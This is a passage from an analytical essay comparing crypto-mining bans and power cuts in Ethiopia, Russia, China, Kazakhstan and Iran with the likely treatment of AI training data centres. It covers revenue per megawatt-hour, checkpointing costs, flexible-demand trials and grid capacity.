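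The 2025 tariff included a discount for miners during power shortages. If supply fell to between 60% and 69% of the expected level, customers on the 5-cent rate would pay 4.125 cents for the electricity they received.

This can be a surprisingly good deal for the miner, but only when mining pays badly. The newer machine in Belov's comparison earned about 5.9 cents per kWh on 6 December 2026. At that rate, for every 100 kWh in the contract, full supply at 5 cents would leave the owner 88 cents, while 65 kWh at the discounted rate would leave $1.14. A week earlier, when revenue was higher, full supply would have left $3.00 and reduced supply $2.52. The discount doesn't cover rent, wages or the cost of idle machines in either case, and most machines are idle at 23% of contracted power.

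An AI developer would presumably negotiate a better contract than these, but it would still depend on a state-owned supplier that can put other customers first in a drought.

### Whether the miners left

Most miners had not left by early October. Capital Newspaper's *EEP’s power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026) reports that "technology companies", a category that must consist largely of miners, provided 26.7% of EEP's domestic revenue between July and early October. They paid about 6.5 billion birr, roughly half what miners had paid in an average quarter the year before.

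Despite losing revenue from miners, EEP took in 31 billion birr for the quarter, 14% above target and 4 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. It had lowered its projections because of the drought, which made the target easier to beat. Losing the miners' dollars may have hurt more. EEP reported $76.62 million in export revenue, about twice what its birr figures for exports imply, and the gap is close to what technology companies paid. If the dollar total includes their payments, miners and foreign buyers together brought in about as much as miners alone had averaged the year before.

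The mining company BitFuFu agreed in October 2024 to buy control of an 80 MW site in Ethiopia. It paid $4.1 million and installed about 13,700 machines but never completed the purchase. According to Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026), the site's power supplier sent the local owner a notice on 28 September 2026 demanding overdue payments within ten days and threatening to seize collateral. BitFuFu was considering arbitration and asking for its machines back.

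So not every miner in Ethiopia was a model customer. But the notice came a month after Ashebir had announced the 23% level, and he had attributed the general cuts to a lack of water, not to debts. BitFuFu's machines were also old. They had a book value of about $127 each, and on average they were about as fast as the older machine in Belov's table, which would lose money at any of EEP's current standard rates. An owner with machines like these may leave because of the tariff even if the rain returns.

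Other miners stayed, at least for a while. Bitdeer (2026) still listed its 50 MW Ethiopian site as online at the end of July. EEP had promised to review the cuts in October, once it knew how much water the rainy season had provided. Its communications director had said in September that it might terminate the contracts. By mid-November, EEP had published its quarterly results without announcing termination or a return to full supply.

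### Russia bans mining by region

Russia has a much larger mining industry, and its government wants to keep it. Wiśniewska (2026), in *The Kremlin attempts to take control of Russia’s cryptocurrency market*, reports that the country ranked second in Bitcoin mining in 2025, behind the United States. The authorities let exporters and banks settle foreign trade in cryptocurrency, which helps them get around Western sanctions. In 2024 the government also created a register of miners and set rules for their taxes and access to electricity.

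Under that system, mining is generally legal, but the federal government can ban it in all or part of a region where electricity is short. A ban applies to registered, taxpaying companies that have paid their electricity bills as well as to people who steal power. Russia is still a less clear test than Ethiopia of whether governments will cut off paying miners, because theft and misuse of cheap household tariffs were common in some of the affected places.

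Russia's first bans took effect in January 2025 and run until March 2031. They applied all year round in six republics in the North Caucasus and four Ukrainian regions under Russian occupation. In parts of Siberia, where heating pushes up demand in winter, mining was at first illegal only from mid-November to mid-March. The government soon extended the ban to the whole year in the south of Irkutsk region, one of the country's main mining areas.

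A winter ban of this kind stops a miner from operating for about 120 days a year. Iran's licensed miners lost more time and had little or no warning. A Russian miner could look up the dates years ahead and move the machines elsewhere or leave them idle for the winter. But miners can't rely too much on those dates, because a seasonal ban can become permanent, as it did in Irkutsk.

Russia's government extended the bans to Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk region from 15 August 2026 until the end of 2032. Business FM's *В Московском регионе и части Курской области запретят майнинг на шесть лет* (2026) reported the decision two weeks before it took effect, so miners may have had only that long to shut down.

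The bans in all these places prohibit mining, including through a mining pool, but do not limit how much power a computing site may use, so other data centres can keep operating. This is especially important in Moscow, which has most of Russia's commercial data centres. A ban on every large computing site there would have disrupted banks, shops and government services. A developer training an AI model in Moscow might still have to wait for a grid connection, but the mining ban would not apply, and the miners' departure might even leave more power available.

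## Whether the bans ended mining, moved it or drove it into hiding

A miner barred from operating in Moscow can move the machines to another region or country, or run them secretly where they are. So a ban can appear to have ended mining in one place while the amount of mining worldwide hardly changes. The table applies the three senses of "close" to each place.

| Place | New miners barred | Existing miners cut off | Mining gone |
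|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, 2021 | Yes, May–June 2021 | No, about 12% of world mining in June 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | No, but licence needed since 2023 | Yes, January 2022 | No, 78 registered companies in August 2026 |
| Iran | Only without a licence | Licensed miners, repeatedly since 2021 | No, most of it hidden |
| Kosovo | Yes, January 2022, perhaps only briefly | Partly, by police raids | Unknown |
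| Abkhazia | Yes, December 2020 | Partly, by raids | No, 40–45 MW by the energy minister's estimate |
| Ethiopia | New contracts, August 2025 | By about three quarters, August 2026 | No |
| Russia's restricted regions | Yes, from January 2025 | Yes, in some places only in winter | Unknown |

All seven governments cut off at least some existing miners, but there is no good evidence that mining ended anywhere on the list. The last column is the least certain, because miners who defy a ban try to hide where they are.

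### How researchers locate miners

Anyone can estimate the world's total hash rate from the mining target and the pace at which new blocks appear, but locating the machines is harder. The best-known map comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and relies on data from mining pools. A pool sees the internet address of each miner who connects to its servers, and the address usually reveals the country. According to the centre's *Methodology*, a few pools send Cambridge their miners' total hash rate for each country. Cambridge then assumes that all other miners are distributed across countries in the same way.

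That is a big assumption, since the participating pools have covered only 32–38% of world hash rate, and most of them once had their headquarters in China. Miners can also use a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy service to appear to be in a different country. Cambridge's figures for January 2022 put 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although its researchers know of no meaningful mining in either. Miners normally have a reason to connect to a nearby server, because a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing, but a miner who fears a police raid may accept that risk.

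Cambridge's mining map seems to have been accurate before China's ban. In April 2021, a flooded coal mine in the Chinese region of Xinjiang led to safety inspections that shut several power plants and left Bitcoin miners without electricity for about a week. Scharnowski and Shi (2026), in *Bitcoin blackout*, found that the world hash rate fell by about 24%, close to the share of about 25% that Cambridge had estimated for Xinjiang.

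The table combines Cambridge's figures with newer ones from Luxor, which sells software and services to miners and runs the Hashrate Index site. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Luxor combines pool data with evidence from machine sales and from the software installed on the machines.

| Share of world hash rate | China | Kazakhstan | Iran | Estimate by |
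|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 1.4% | – | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | 8.2% | 4.6% | Cambridge |
| August 2021 | 0% | 18.1% | 3.1% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 13.2% | 0.1% | Cambridge |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% | Luxor |

Cambridge's data for Kazakhstan ends in January 2022, when the country cut off its miners, so it doesn't show how much mining continued afterwards. Luxor estimates Kazakhstan's mining at 15 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 15 quintillion guesses a second, in June 2026, compared with Cambridge's peak of 27 EH/s in October 2021. Electricity use probably fell further, because newer machines make more guesses per watt. Cambridge's world estimate for December 2025 works out at about 20 watts per trillion guesses a second. At that rate, Kazakhstan's miners would be using about 300 MW, down from roughly 1,000 MW in autumn 2021.

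Iran's figures are much less reliable. Cambridge recorded its share as 0.1% in January 2022, or 0.23 EH/s. A month earlier, the head of the grid company had estimated that unlicensed mining alone used over 600 MW. Even if those machines needed five times as much power per guess as the older of Belov's two models, they would have produced about 5 EH/s, more than twenty times what Cambridge recorded. Either the official estimate was far too high or the map missed nearly all of Iran's hidden miners.

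Luxor's data has the same problem. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts Iran at roughly 9 EH/s before February 2026, while an Iranian official estimated that mining was using more than 1,400 MW in late 2025. Both figures can be right only if Iranian machines use nearly seven times as much power per guess as Belov's older machine. Iran's fall to 2 EH/s by June 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of its mining bans, because Philpot attributes it to American and Israeli strikes on military and energy sites in late February.

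Ethiopia is a better place to check Luxor's estimates because its miners pay electricity bills. Their payments imply an average draw of 850 to 1,100 MW in the year to July 2026. Luxor's estimate of 23 EH/s for June would need only about 470 MW at the world's average efficiency. Ethiopian miners seem to have older machines than most, which could explain some of the gap, but Luxor may also be missing some miners. Luxor's country shares are reliable enough to show which countries host a lot of mining, but not to show that a country has none.

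### What happened after China's ban

The largest test of whether bans displace mining began on 21 May 2021, when a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown. George, Han and Salvo (2026) report in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* that by 18 June the four provinces with about 90% of the country's mining had all issued strict orders against it. Officially, the crackdown was meant to reduce carbon emissions and free up electricity. But these provinces were sending 35% of the electricity they generated to the rest of China, so they were hardly short of power. Their bans are therefore more useful as evidence of where miners go than of why governments expel them.

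World hash rate fell by 38% in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an update to the Cambridge map. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the hash rate had almost recovered by 21 December, seven months after the announcement, and set a record in February 2022.

The reward for taking in the expelled machines was large. With 38% fewer guesses being made for the same coins, miners still operating would earn about 60% more per guess if the coin price did not change. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) therefore argues that hash rate should recover after a ban unless the ban permanently lowers the coin price, though a shortage of new machines can delay the recovery.

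Country shares make migration in the first months look larger than it was. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2% in April to 18.1% in August, but it would have reached about 15% even if all of China's miners had switched off and none had moved, because the world total shrank. The United States' share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and would have reached 31% under the same assumption.

Hash rates are better evidence of growth. Cambridge's figure for the United States rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) also describes trucks full of mining machines crossing the border from China into Kazakhstan. The head of one company there was getting dozens of calls a day from Chinese miners looking for space, although the company had just built a 180 MW farm.

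A good deal of mining stayed in China. Cambridge recorded none there in July and August, then 30 EH/s in September, more than anyone could have rebuilt in a month. The world total rose by only about 16 EH/s that September, so the other 14 EH/s must previously have been counted in other countries. Presumably many Chinese miners had never stopped, but had used foreign proxies during the crackdown and felt safe enough by September to connect through Chinese ones. If so, at least a tenth of the world's mining in August was in China but counted elsewhere.

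Five years after the ban, Luxor still ranks China third in the world for Bitcoin mining, with 115 EH/s in June 2026. At the world's average efficiency, that would take about 2.3 gigawatts. The authorities are still trying to enforce the ban. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumours of police raids, and Philpot links an 8% fall in China's hashrate over the year to enforcement in Xinjiang.

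### How much mining moved

In a working paper, George and colleagues measure the movement with official electricity and trade statistics, which don't depend on where miners claim to be. They compare changes in mining provinces with changes in other provinces over the same period, adjusting for weather and season. The ban cut electricity use by about 5% in each mining province, or 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month in total, equal to a constant 6.4 gigawatts. Of the four mining provinces, only Sichuan had no clear fall. It was slow to enforce the ban, and its many small dams may have supplied hidden miners.

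Trade figures suggest that mining moved mainly to the United States. US imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to imports of similar electronic goods. They peaked several months after the ban, which suggests that the rise came from American miners expanding to take advantage of the ban as well as from Chinese owners getting rid of idle machines. Electricity use in the five main American mining states rose enough to offset 31% of the fall in China.

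That share probably understates the worldwide offset, because it counts only the United States. If mining added 1,000 MW in Kazakhstan, the offset would rise to about 42%. George and colleagues found no significant change in electricity use in other mining countries, but they estimated a single effect for the whole group. That estimate could easily have missed growth in Kazakhstan, because the group also included Canada, where Cambridge's figures show little growth between August 2021 and January 2022, and Russia, where they show a fall. Still, the offset seems to have been well below 100%, even though hash rate recovered completely. Newer machines could make as many guesses as the old ones with much less electricity.

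In the peer-reviewed study *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems*, Gill, Stinner and Tyrell (2026) traced the American side of the migration site by site. They found 165 industrial sites and confirmed that 112 were running at the end of 2024, with a capacity of 9,235 MW. Over half of that capacity was in Texas, where the largest increase came in 2022. Miners could build quickly there partly because they reused old industrial connections, including the substation of a former aluminium plant. Of the factors they tested to explain why miners chose one state over another, only the price of industrial electricity made a significant difference.

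They calculate that these sites had 69% of world hash rate in early 2025, far above Luxor's 37% for the United States in June 2026. Their figure assumes that every machine was a recent, efficient model. At the world's average efficiency in late 2025, the same sites would have had about half, and machines were probably less efficient at the start of that year. Luxor's estimate is probably closer, though it may be somewhat low.

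### One closed country and the next open one

Miners moved from China to Kazakhstan, but within months some of Kazakhstan's own miners were leaving. Fortune (2021) reports that Didar Bekbau, whose company had just closed its mining farm in the south of the country, said operations were moving to Russia and the United States for steadier power. BigBlock Datacenter moved its machines from Kazakhstan to Siberia, and Russia has since banned mining in parts of Siberia.

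Mining keeps appearing in new countries. Luxor estimates that the combined hashrate of Kazakhstan and Iran fell by 11 EH/s between June 2025 and June 2026, while four smaller hosts, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Bolivia and Pakistan, together gained about 10 EH/s. The machines added in the second group may not be the same ones that left the first.

This matters for the argument about AI because the argument's second premise concerns one country at a time, while its conclusion covers cheap-power refuges in general. Even if every refuge closed once its grid ran short, a developer would need only one that was still open, and only for the weeks or months a training run takes. Kazakhstan was a major mining host for about eight months, from China's announcement until its own cut-off in January 2022.

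### What it would take for hosts to run out

For bans to end mining, many countries would have to close to miners at about the same time. China's ban is a partial example, because it expelled a large part of the industry within weeks. The Block reported that hosting space in Kazakhstan became scarce and that its price rose from below 5 cents per kWh to about 6. That increase would hurt owners of old machines, but it did not stop the migration, and world hash rate was growing again by July.

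New hosts would also have to stop appearing. *Spatial analysis of global Bitcoin mining* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used records from a leading pool to find mining in 139 countries and regions between June 2018 and May 2019. Most had very little. Of the 7,205 cells into which the study divided the Earth's surface, 18 held 62% of the hash rate. So a miner with a few machines can go almost anywhere, but far fewer places can host a large farm.

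To end mining, large grids in rich countries would have to exclude miners, as would the places miners moved to after earlier bans. At the end of 2024, American miners were building another 5,763 MW, almost as much as China's ban had removed from its mining provinces. Texas cannot host unlimited mining, since Gill and colleagues found that the arrival of miners raised local wholesale electricity prices at night by about 20%, though higher prices are far from a ban.

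Finally, governments would have to apply the limits to everyone. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining on 7 May 2026, when demand for electricity was at a nine-year high. Luxor's estimate of the country's hash rate still rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. A Venezuelan mining analyst quoted by Philpot says the state does most of the mining, with power that the grid cannot otherwise use. A country's limits can thus keep out private users but not the government or its partners.

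All these conditions are unlikely to hold for miners, who can split 100 MW among ten countries if no single country has room for all of it. An AI developer that needs the whole 100 MW in one place has fewer possible hosts, so it could run out of them sooner.

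## Mining farms and AI data centres compared as users a government might cut

Governments could easily cut off crypto miners because few other people lost anything when a mining farm stopped. The claim that grid limits would also shut out AI training depends on training runs being just as easy to spare. An AI data centre shares some of a mining farm's weaknesses, but it earns far more per unit of electricity, so its owner can do more to keep the power on.

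### What 100 MW earns

To find a miner's revenue per megawatt-hour (MWh), divide what all miners earn in a day by the electricity they all use.

Bitcoin's difficulty measures how many guesses miners need on average to find a block, with each unit standing for about 4.3 billion guesses. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts it at 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026. At one block every ten minutes, the network was therefore making about 1,039 quintillion guesses a second. If it used 20 watts per trillion guesses a second, the average that Cambridge's estimate for December 2025 implies, it would draw 20.8 gigawatts, or about 498,500 MWh a day.

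According to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained*, miners earned 453.25 bitcoins in the 144 blocks (about one day) ending on 30 November, when a bitcoin cost $58,918.

(453.25 × $58,918) ÷ 498,500 MWh = about $54 per MWh

By 6 December revenue per guess had fallen by another 26%, on Belov's figure, which leaves about $40 per MWh.

For AI, the closest equivalent is the rent on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for Nvidia's B300 on 28 November. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a London cluster of 96 chips from the same Blackwell Ultra generation that used 130 kilowatts, or 1.35 kilowatts per chip including its share of the servers and network. If cooling and losses add another 20%, each chip needs about 1.63 kilowatts,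 and a 100 MW site could hold about 61,500 chips. A further assumption is that the owner rents them out for 80% of the hours but powers them all the time.

($10.85 × 80%) ÷ 1.625 kWh = $5.34 per kWh, or about $5,340 per MWh

The price of the chips is harder to establish. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, says that rents on the slightly older B200 repay a provider's investment in about nine months. If nine months of continuous rent would also repay the investment in a B300, it costs about $71,000, or $44 million per MW. Over a working life of four years (35,040 hours), that is $1,250 per MWh. If each machine at the mining site costs $2,000, draws 3.5 kilowatts and also lasts four years, the equivalent figure is $16 per MWh.

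| 100 MW site | Mining | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $57 million | $4.4 billion |
| Revenue per MWh | $40 | $5,340 |
| Revenue per day | $95,000 | $12.8 million |
| Highest bearable power price, hardware already bought | 4 cents/kWh | $5.34/kWh |
| Highest bearable power price, hardware still to buy | 2.3 cents/kWh | $4.09/kWh |
| Loss from a 24-hour cut, with power at 4 cents | about zero | $12.7 million |

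These figures leave out buildings, wages, interest and tax. The AI column also uses rent as the value of a training run, although a developer that trains on its own chips collects no rent and instead gives up the rent somebody else would have paid.

Efficiency matters more for mining than for AI, but even with the newer of Belov's two machines, a miner could afford only 5.9 cents per kWh. So no reasonable choice of machine would let miners pay as much for electricity as AI data centres can.

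The rent is the weakest assumption for AI because the chip rental market is unsettled. CFi.CN cites an index showing that B200 rents rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The life of the chips is also uncertain, since newer chips may make them uncompetitive before they wear out.

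| Change in assumptions | Highest price per kWh, chips still to buy | Highest price per kWh, chips already bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.09 | $5.34 |
| Chips last two years instead of four | $2.84 | $5.34 |
| Rent halves | $1.42 | $2.67 |
| Rent halves and chips last two years | 17 cents | $2.67 |
| Rent falls by three quarters | 8 cents | $1.34 |

If rents fell by three quarters, developers would have little reason to build new sites except where power was cheap. But the owner of an existing site would still rather pay $1.34 per kWh than switch off, which is more than 30 times what the average miner could pay on 6 December. A tariff high enough to drive out every miner would therefore have almost no effect on an AI data centre that was already running.

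### What an interruption costs

A miner loses only time in a power cut, because each guess is independent of the last and there is no unfinished work to save. On 6 December, a site with average machines and electricity at 4 cents would have saved $800 from a day without power, because its electricity cost that much more than the machines earned. With the newest machines, the owner would have lost about $45,000.

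During a training run, chips slightly adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model after each batch of data, and every adjustment starts from the result of the one before. The chips hold these numbers in working memory, which a power failure wipes. Developers therefore use checkpointing, which means periodically copying the state of the run to permanent storage, including the model's numbers and the run's place in the data. After a failure, they load the latest copy and repeat whatever the run did after it.

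Saving often wastes time on copying, and saving seldom means repeating more work. Suppose each save stops the run for *s* minutes, the saves are *T* minutes apart, and an unannounced cut comes every *M* minutes on average. A cut typically falls halfway between saves, so the share of time lost is

*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). With one-minute saves and one cut a week, the developer should save about every 142 minutes and would lose 1.4% of the time. If each restart also took an hour, the loss would be 2%. With a cut every day, it would be about 8%. Both figures exclude the outage itself.

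Lost work is therefore a small part of what a power cut costs. If the 100 MW site in the example lost power for 24 hours without warning, the owner would lose about 71 minutes of work and an hour of restarting, together worth $1.2 million at current rents. The idle day would cost $12.7 million. With a few minutes' warning, the developer could save its progress just before the cut and avoid repeating any work, but the site would still be idle for the day.

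Long power cuts do more damage to a training run than sudden ones. Enegix, the company with Kazakhstan's largest mining farm, lost power for four to six hours a day in late 2021. Under such cuts, a training run that needs 90 days of continuous power would take 114 to 127 days, including an hour to restart after each cut. The delay is expensive, but the developer still gets the model. At 23% of contracted power, the level Ethiopia imposed on miners in August 2026, the same run would take more than a year if its speed fell in proportion to its power.

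### Data centres that reduce demand on request

Developers may be able to run AI data centres on reduced power instead of shutting them down. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) tested software that slows or pauses AI jobs when the grid is short of power. In May 2025 they used it on 256 GPUs in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days of high demand, the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within the slowdown its user had supposedly agreed to.

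Much of the result depended on those agreements. The researchers sorted jobs into four classes, from no slowdown to a loss of up to half the normal speed, and put all training from scratch in the slowest class. This kind of training also slowed more than other jobs when they placed moderate limits on the chips' power. A developer racing a competitor might not agree to put its training in that class.

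The London trial by Williams and colleagues was more demanding. Over five days, the British company National Grid and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, sent the cluster 22 requests based on real events, some with no warning. One request imitated the sudden loss of generation after a 2019 lightning strike, and the cluster shed about 30% of its load within 40 seconds. In other tests it shed 40% in about a minute and held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. The trial set more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all.

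Both research teams include staff of Emerald AI, which makes the software, and both clusters were roughly a thousandth the size of a 100 MW site. A larger problem is that the clusters ran many jobs at once. In London, the important jobs kept nearly their full speed because the software delayed less important ones. One big training run can fill a whole data centre, leaving no less important jobs to delay. The software could still slow that run, but this would delay the developer's model.

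Even so, a site that can cut its demand by 30 or 40 MW for a few hours would be useful to a grid that runs short at the evening peak. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the United States could connect up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. The 100 MW site would then give up to 5,000 MWh a year, or about $27 million of its $4.7 billion in rent.

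In a drought, delaying computing jobs by ten hours saves hardly any of the water that a hydroelectric dam needs for the next six months, because the jobs still use their electricity later. Ethiopia needed its miners to use less energy in total, and an AI site could have helped only by doing less work.

An AI company can also pay other people to use less electricity. In June 2026 Google agreed to fund a 100 MW "virtual power plant", a network of homes and businesses that cut their demand on request. Google's head of data centre energy said this was often quicker and cheaper than making the company's own data centres flexible (Lutz 2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*). By October the target had risen to more than 1,000 MW (Howland 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). The scheme is in PJM, the largest US electricity market, where users earned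 $523.6 million in 2025 for agreeing to reduce demand, mostly in emergencies.

The same arrangement would be cheap for an AI developer in a poor country. The average Iranian home draws about a quarter of a kilowatt, so 400,000 homes use as much as the 100 MW site. If the site's owner paid each household 50 cents to go without power for two hours, the total would be $200,000, and the site would keep about $1.1 million in rent. At Iran's subsidised price, 50 cents buys more than a week's electricity for the average home, so many families might accept. But whoever arranged this would also have to defend cutting power to homes to keep the site running.

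### Jobs, taxes and owners

At the same tariff, a utility earns no more from AI than from mining. At 4 cents per kWh, a 100 MW site of either kind would pay about $35 million a year. The government benefits from AI's higher earnings only if it raises the price or taxes the business. At 10 cents, the AI site would pay $88 million a year with little effect on its business, while the miner would have left.

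If the AI site earns rent, a 1% levy on it would raise another $47 million a year, more than the mining site's entire revenue. But a foreign company that trains its own model may sell nothing in the host country, and its income from the model will be taxable wherever it books its sales. The host could tax chip imports instead, but governments that want investment often waive such taxes, as Kazakhstan's technology incubator did for mining machines.

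Neither business needs many workers. Ethiopia's miners provided at most about three jobs per MW. An AI site needs more skilled staff for its cooling and network, but even ten jobs per MW would mean only 1,000 jobs at a 100 MW site, which uses as much power as 400,000 Iranian homes. Construction employs more people, but most will have left before the first shortage.

Who owns the site probably matters more than how many people it employs. Kazakhstan's government could move against unlicensed farms because their owners had lost their political protection, and nearly all of Ethiopia's mining companies were foreign. A foreign AI developer would have no voters in the host country either, but it might have the backing of a powerful government or share ownership with the host state. Outside pressure could then keep the power on, whereas the argument about AI is that a refuge would close without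 any outside pressure.

### A fixed building and a mobile training run

Miners can load their machines onto a truck, and some left Kazakhstan that way. An AI data centre's hardware costs about 77 times as much per MW as a mining farm's, and it depends on cooling and network equipment that the owner can't quickly rebuild elsewhere. Once a company has spent $4.4 billion on a data centre, it can't credibly threaten to leave over a higher tariff or a few weeks of evening cuts, so the government has more power over it after construction than before. A careful investor will expect this and ask for guarantees before investing.

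The training run itself is much easier to move. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might take up about 15 terabytes, which would take less than four hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If the developer could rent enough suitable chips in another country, it could resume the run there within days. Finding 60,000 of them in one place would be hard when demand is high, but easier during a glut like the one The Information describes. A government that cut off the site would leave the building idle but might not stop the training.

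AI pays much more than mining, and miners with good grid connections have signed contracts to host it. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, reports that the mining company Hut 8 had signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, and that its competitors Core Scientific and TeraWulf had signed multi-billion-dollar deals. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026), from the same site, cites an estimate of more than $70 billion for such contracts across all listed miners. These sites are valuable for their grid connections, which a newcomer may wait years to get.

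Most mining farms can't make this change. *The Last Cheap Watt* points out that AI sites need liquid cooling, backup systems, fibre connections and customers under contract, and that a warehouse built for mining machines may have none of them. It also argues that the grid loses a flexible customer when a farm converts, since an AI site with obligations to its own customers can't simply switch off. The Phoenix and London trials suggest that this argument is too strong for sites with many small jobs, but it is probably right for a site whose whole output is already sold at a guaranteed level of service.

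Paraguay's experience hints at how a utility might treat the two industries differently. Its state power company raised miners' prices from about 3 cents to between 3.7 and 5 cents per kWh and demanded a deposit of about $4.5 million from a 40 MW operator, according to *The Last Cheap Watt*. The number of legal mining companies fell from 71 to 41 in little over a year. The deposit is $112,500 per MW, which is roughly a fifth of what a miner in the 100 MW example pays for machines but would be about 0.25% of what the AI site pays for them.

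### How voters and ministers might see AI

There is a good case that a government would protect AI. Ministers can present a data centre as a step into an advanced industry, which few managed to do for Bitcoin mining. The owner can also afford the country's most expensive electricity. In Kosovo's crisis, imports cost 18.6 euro cents per kWh, a price at which most miners would now lose money and an AI site would lose almost nothing. Even running a 100 MW AI site on diesel generators, at a hypothetical 35 cents per kWh, would cost $840,000 a day, compared with a $12.7 million loss from standing idle. If a country is short of electricity because it lacks the money to buy more, as was partly the case in Kosovo, AI data centres could help pay for it.

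AI data centres' ability to pay more for electricity can also make them unpopular. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 MWh to make a tonne of metal, so at a hypothetical price of $2,800 a tonne it earns $200 in revenue per MWh, before paying for raw materials. It could not outbid an AI site for scarce electricity, though it may employ far more people. If the utility sells to the highest bidder, local factories will pay more or close, and their workers will know that the AI site is the reason.

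Most Americans (84%) fear that data centres will push up their power bills (Stan, 2026, *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres*). The cost of securing enough supply for PJM's peaks has risen more than eightfold in a few years, mainly because of data centres (St. John, 2026, *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*). In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI formed an alliance to promote flexible data centres. *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes an industry that "lately has struggled to notch any wins at all". Flexible data centres can draw less from the grid by using batteries and on-site generation, among other methods (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*).

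Paying households to use less power has still drawn criticism. Cooter (2026), in *Google will pay you to use less power*, objects that Google's virtual power plant produces no electricity and only pays people to turn off their appliances so that others can use the power. The criticism is a little unfair, because the participants volunteer and get paid. But it would be harsher in a place where families had been losing power every evening than it is in a rich country with a working grid.

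The argument's third premise, that AI training is as easy to spare as mining, is therefore wrong for the owners, because a day without power costs the AI company $12.7 million and the miner almost nothing. It is closer to true for the public, since in both cases the host country may lose only a day's electricity payments. Governments under pressure have ranked users by what their own citizens would lose, which would place an AI site that trains models for foreign customers near the miners.

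The owner's loss matters to the government if the government has to pay for it. Importing 2,400 MWh at 15 cents per kWh would cost $360,000, so a state that had promised full compensation would buy the imports and leave the site running. Few miners in Kazakhstan or Ethiopia had similar protection, but an AI developer with billions to invest could insist on it. Such a promise would be hardest to keep in a winter when neighbouring countries had no power to sell either.

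## Whether a large training run fits on a small grid

A government can cut off an AI site only if the local grid could power it. The argument's fourth premise is that a large training run needs more electricity than places with cheap power can supply. This is true of the largest data centres on the smallest grids, but in many other cases it is false, or true only in winter or during a drought.

### What the largest sites and runs draw

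The largest AI data centre operating in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add about 20% at a typical Amazon site, so New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW in total.

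Epoch AI calculates that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

A training run may use only part of a site, or parts of several. In 2025 the largest single runs drew more than 100 MW, and Epoch AI found that their power draw had been growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. Three trends roughly explain that rate. The largest runs use four to five times as much computing each year, but their power draw grows more slowly because the best chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year and developers have been spreading the work over longer runs.

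At that pace, the largest run would draw about 300 MW by December 2026. Yet Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* still puts the record at just over 100 MW, using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. Developers publish little about their newest models, so the data probably lags behind actual runs. A run using all of New Carlisle would need about four times the projected 300 MW.

Smaller loads can still train powerful models. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 GW of 2025-era chips could complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. The run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, was the largest known at the time. If computing is proportional to power, 100 MW could repeat Grok 4's training in the same time. Even 10 MW could complete a run more than twice the size of those behind GPT-4 and other leading models of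 2023 and early 2024.

### Three loads on five grids

The table compares sites that draw 10 MW, 100 MW and 1 GW, cooling included, with demand in five places that have hosted miners.

| Grid | Demand (MW) | Reserve margin | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW | Loads that exceed the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia | 417 (average on a cold day) | Negative in winter | 2.4% | 24% | 240% | All in winter |
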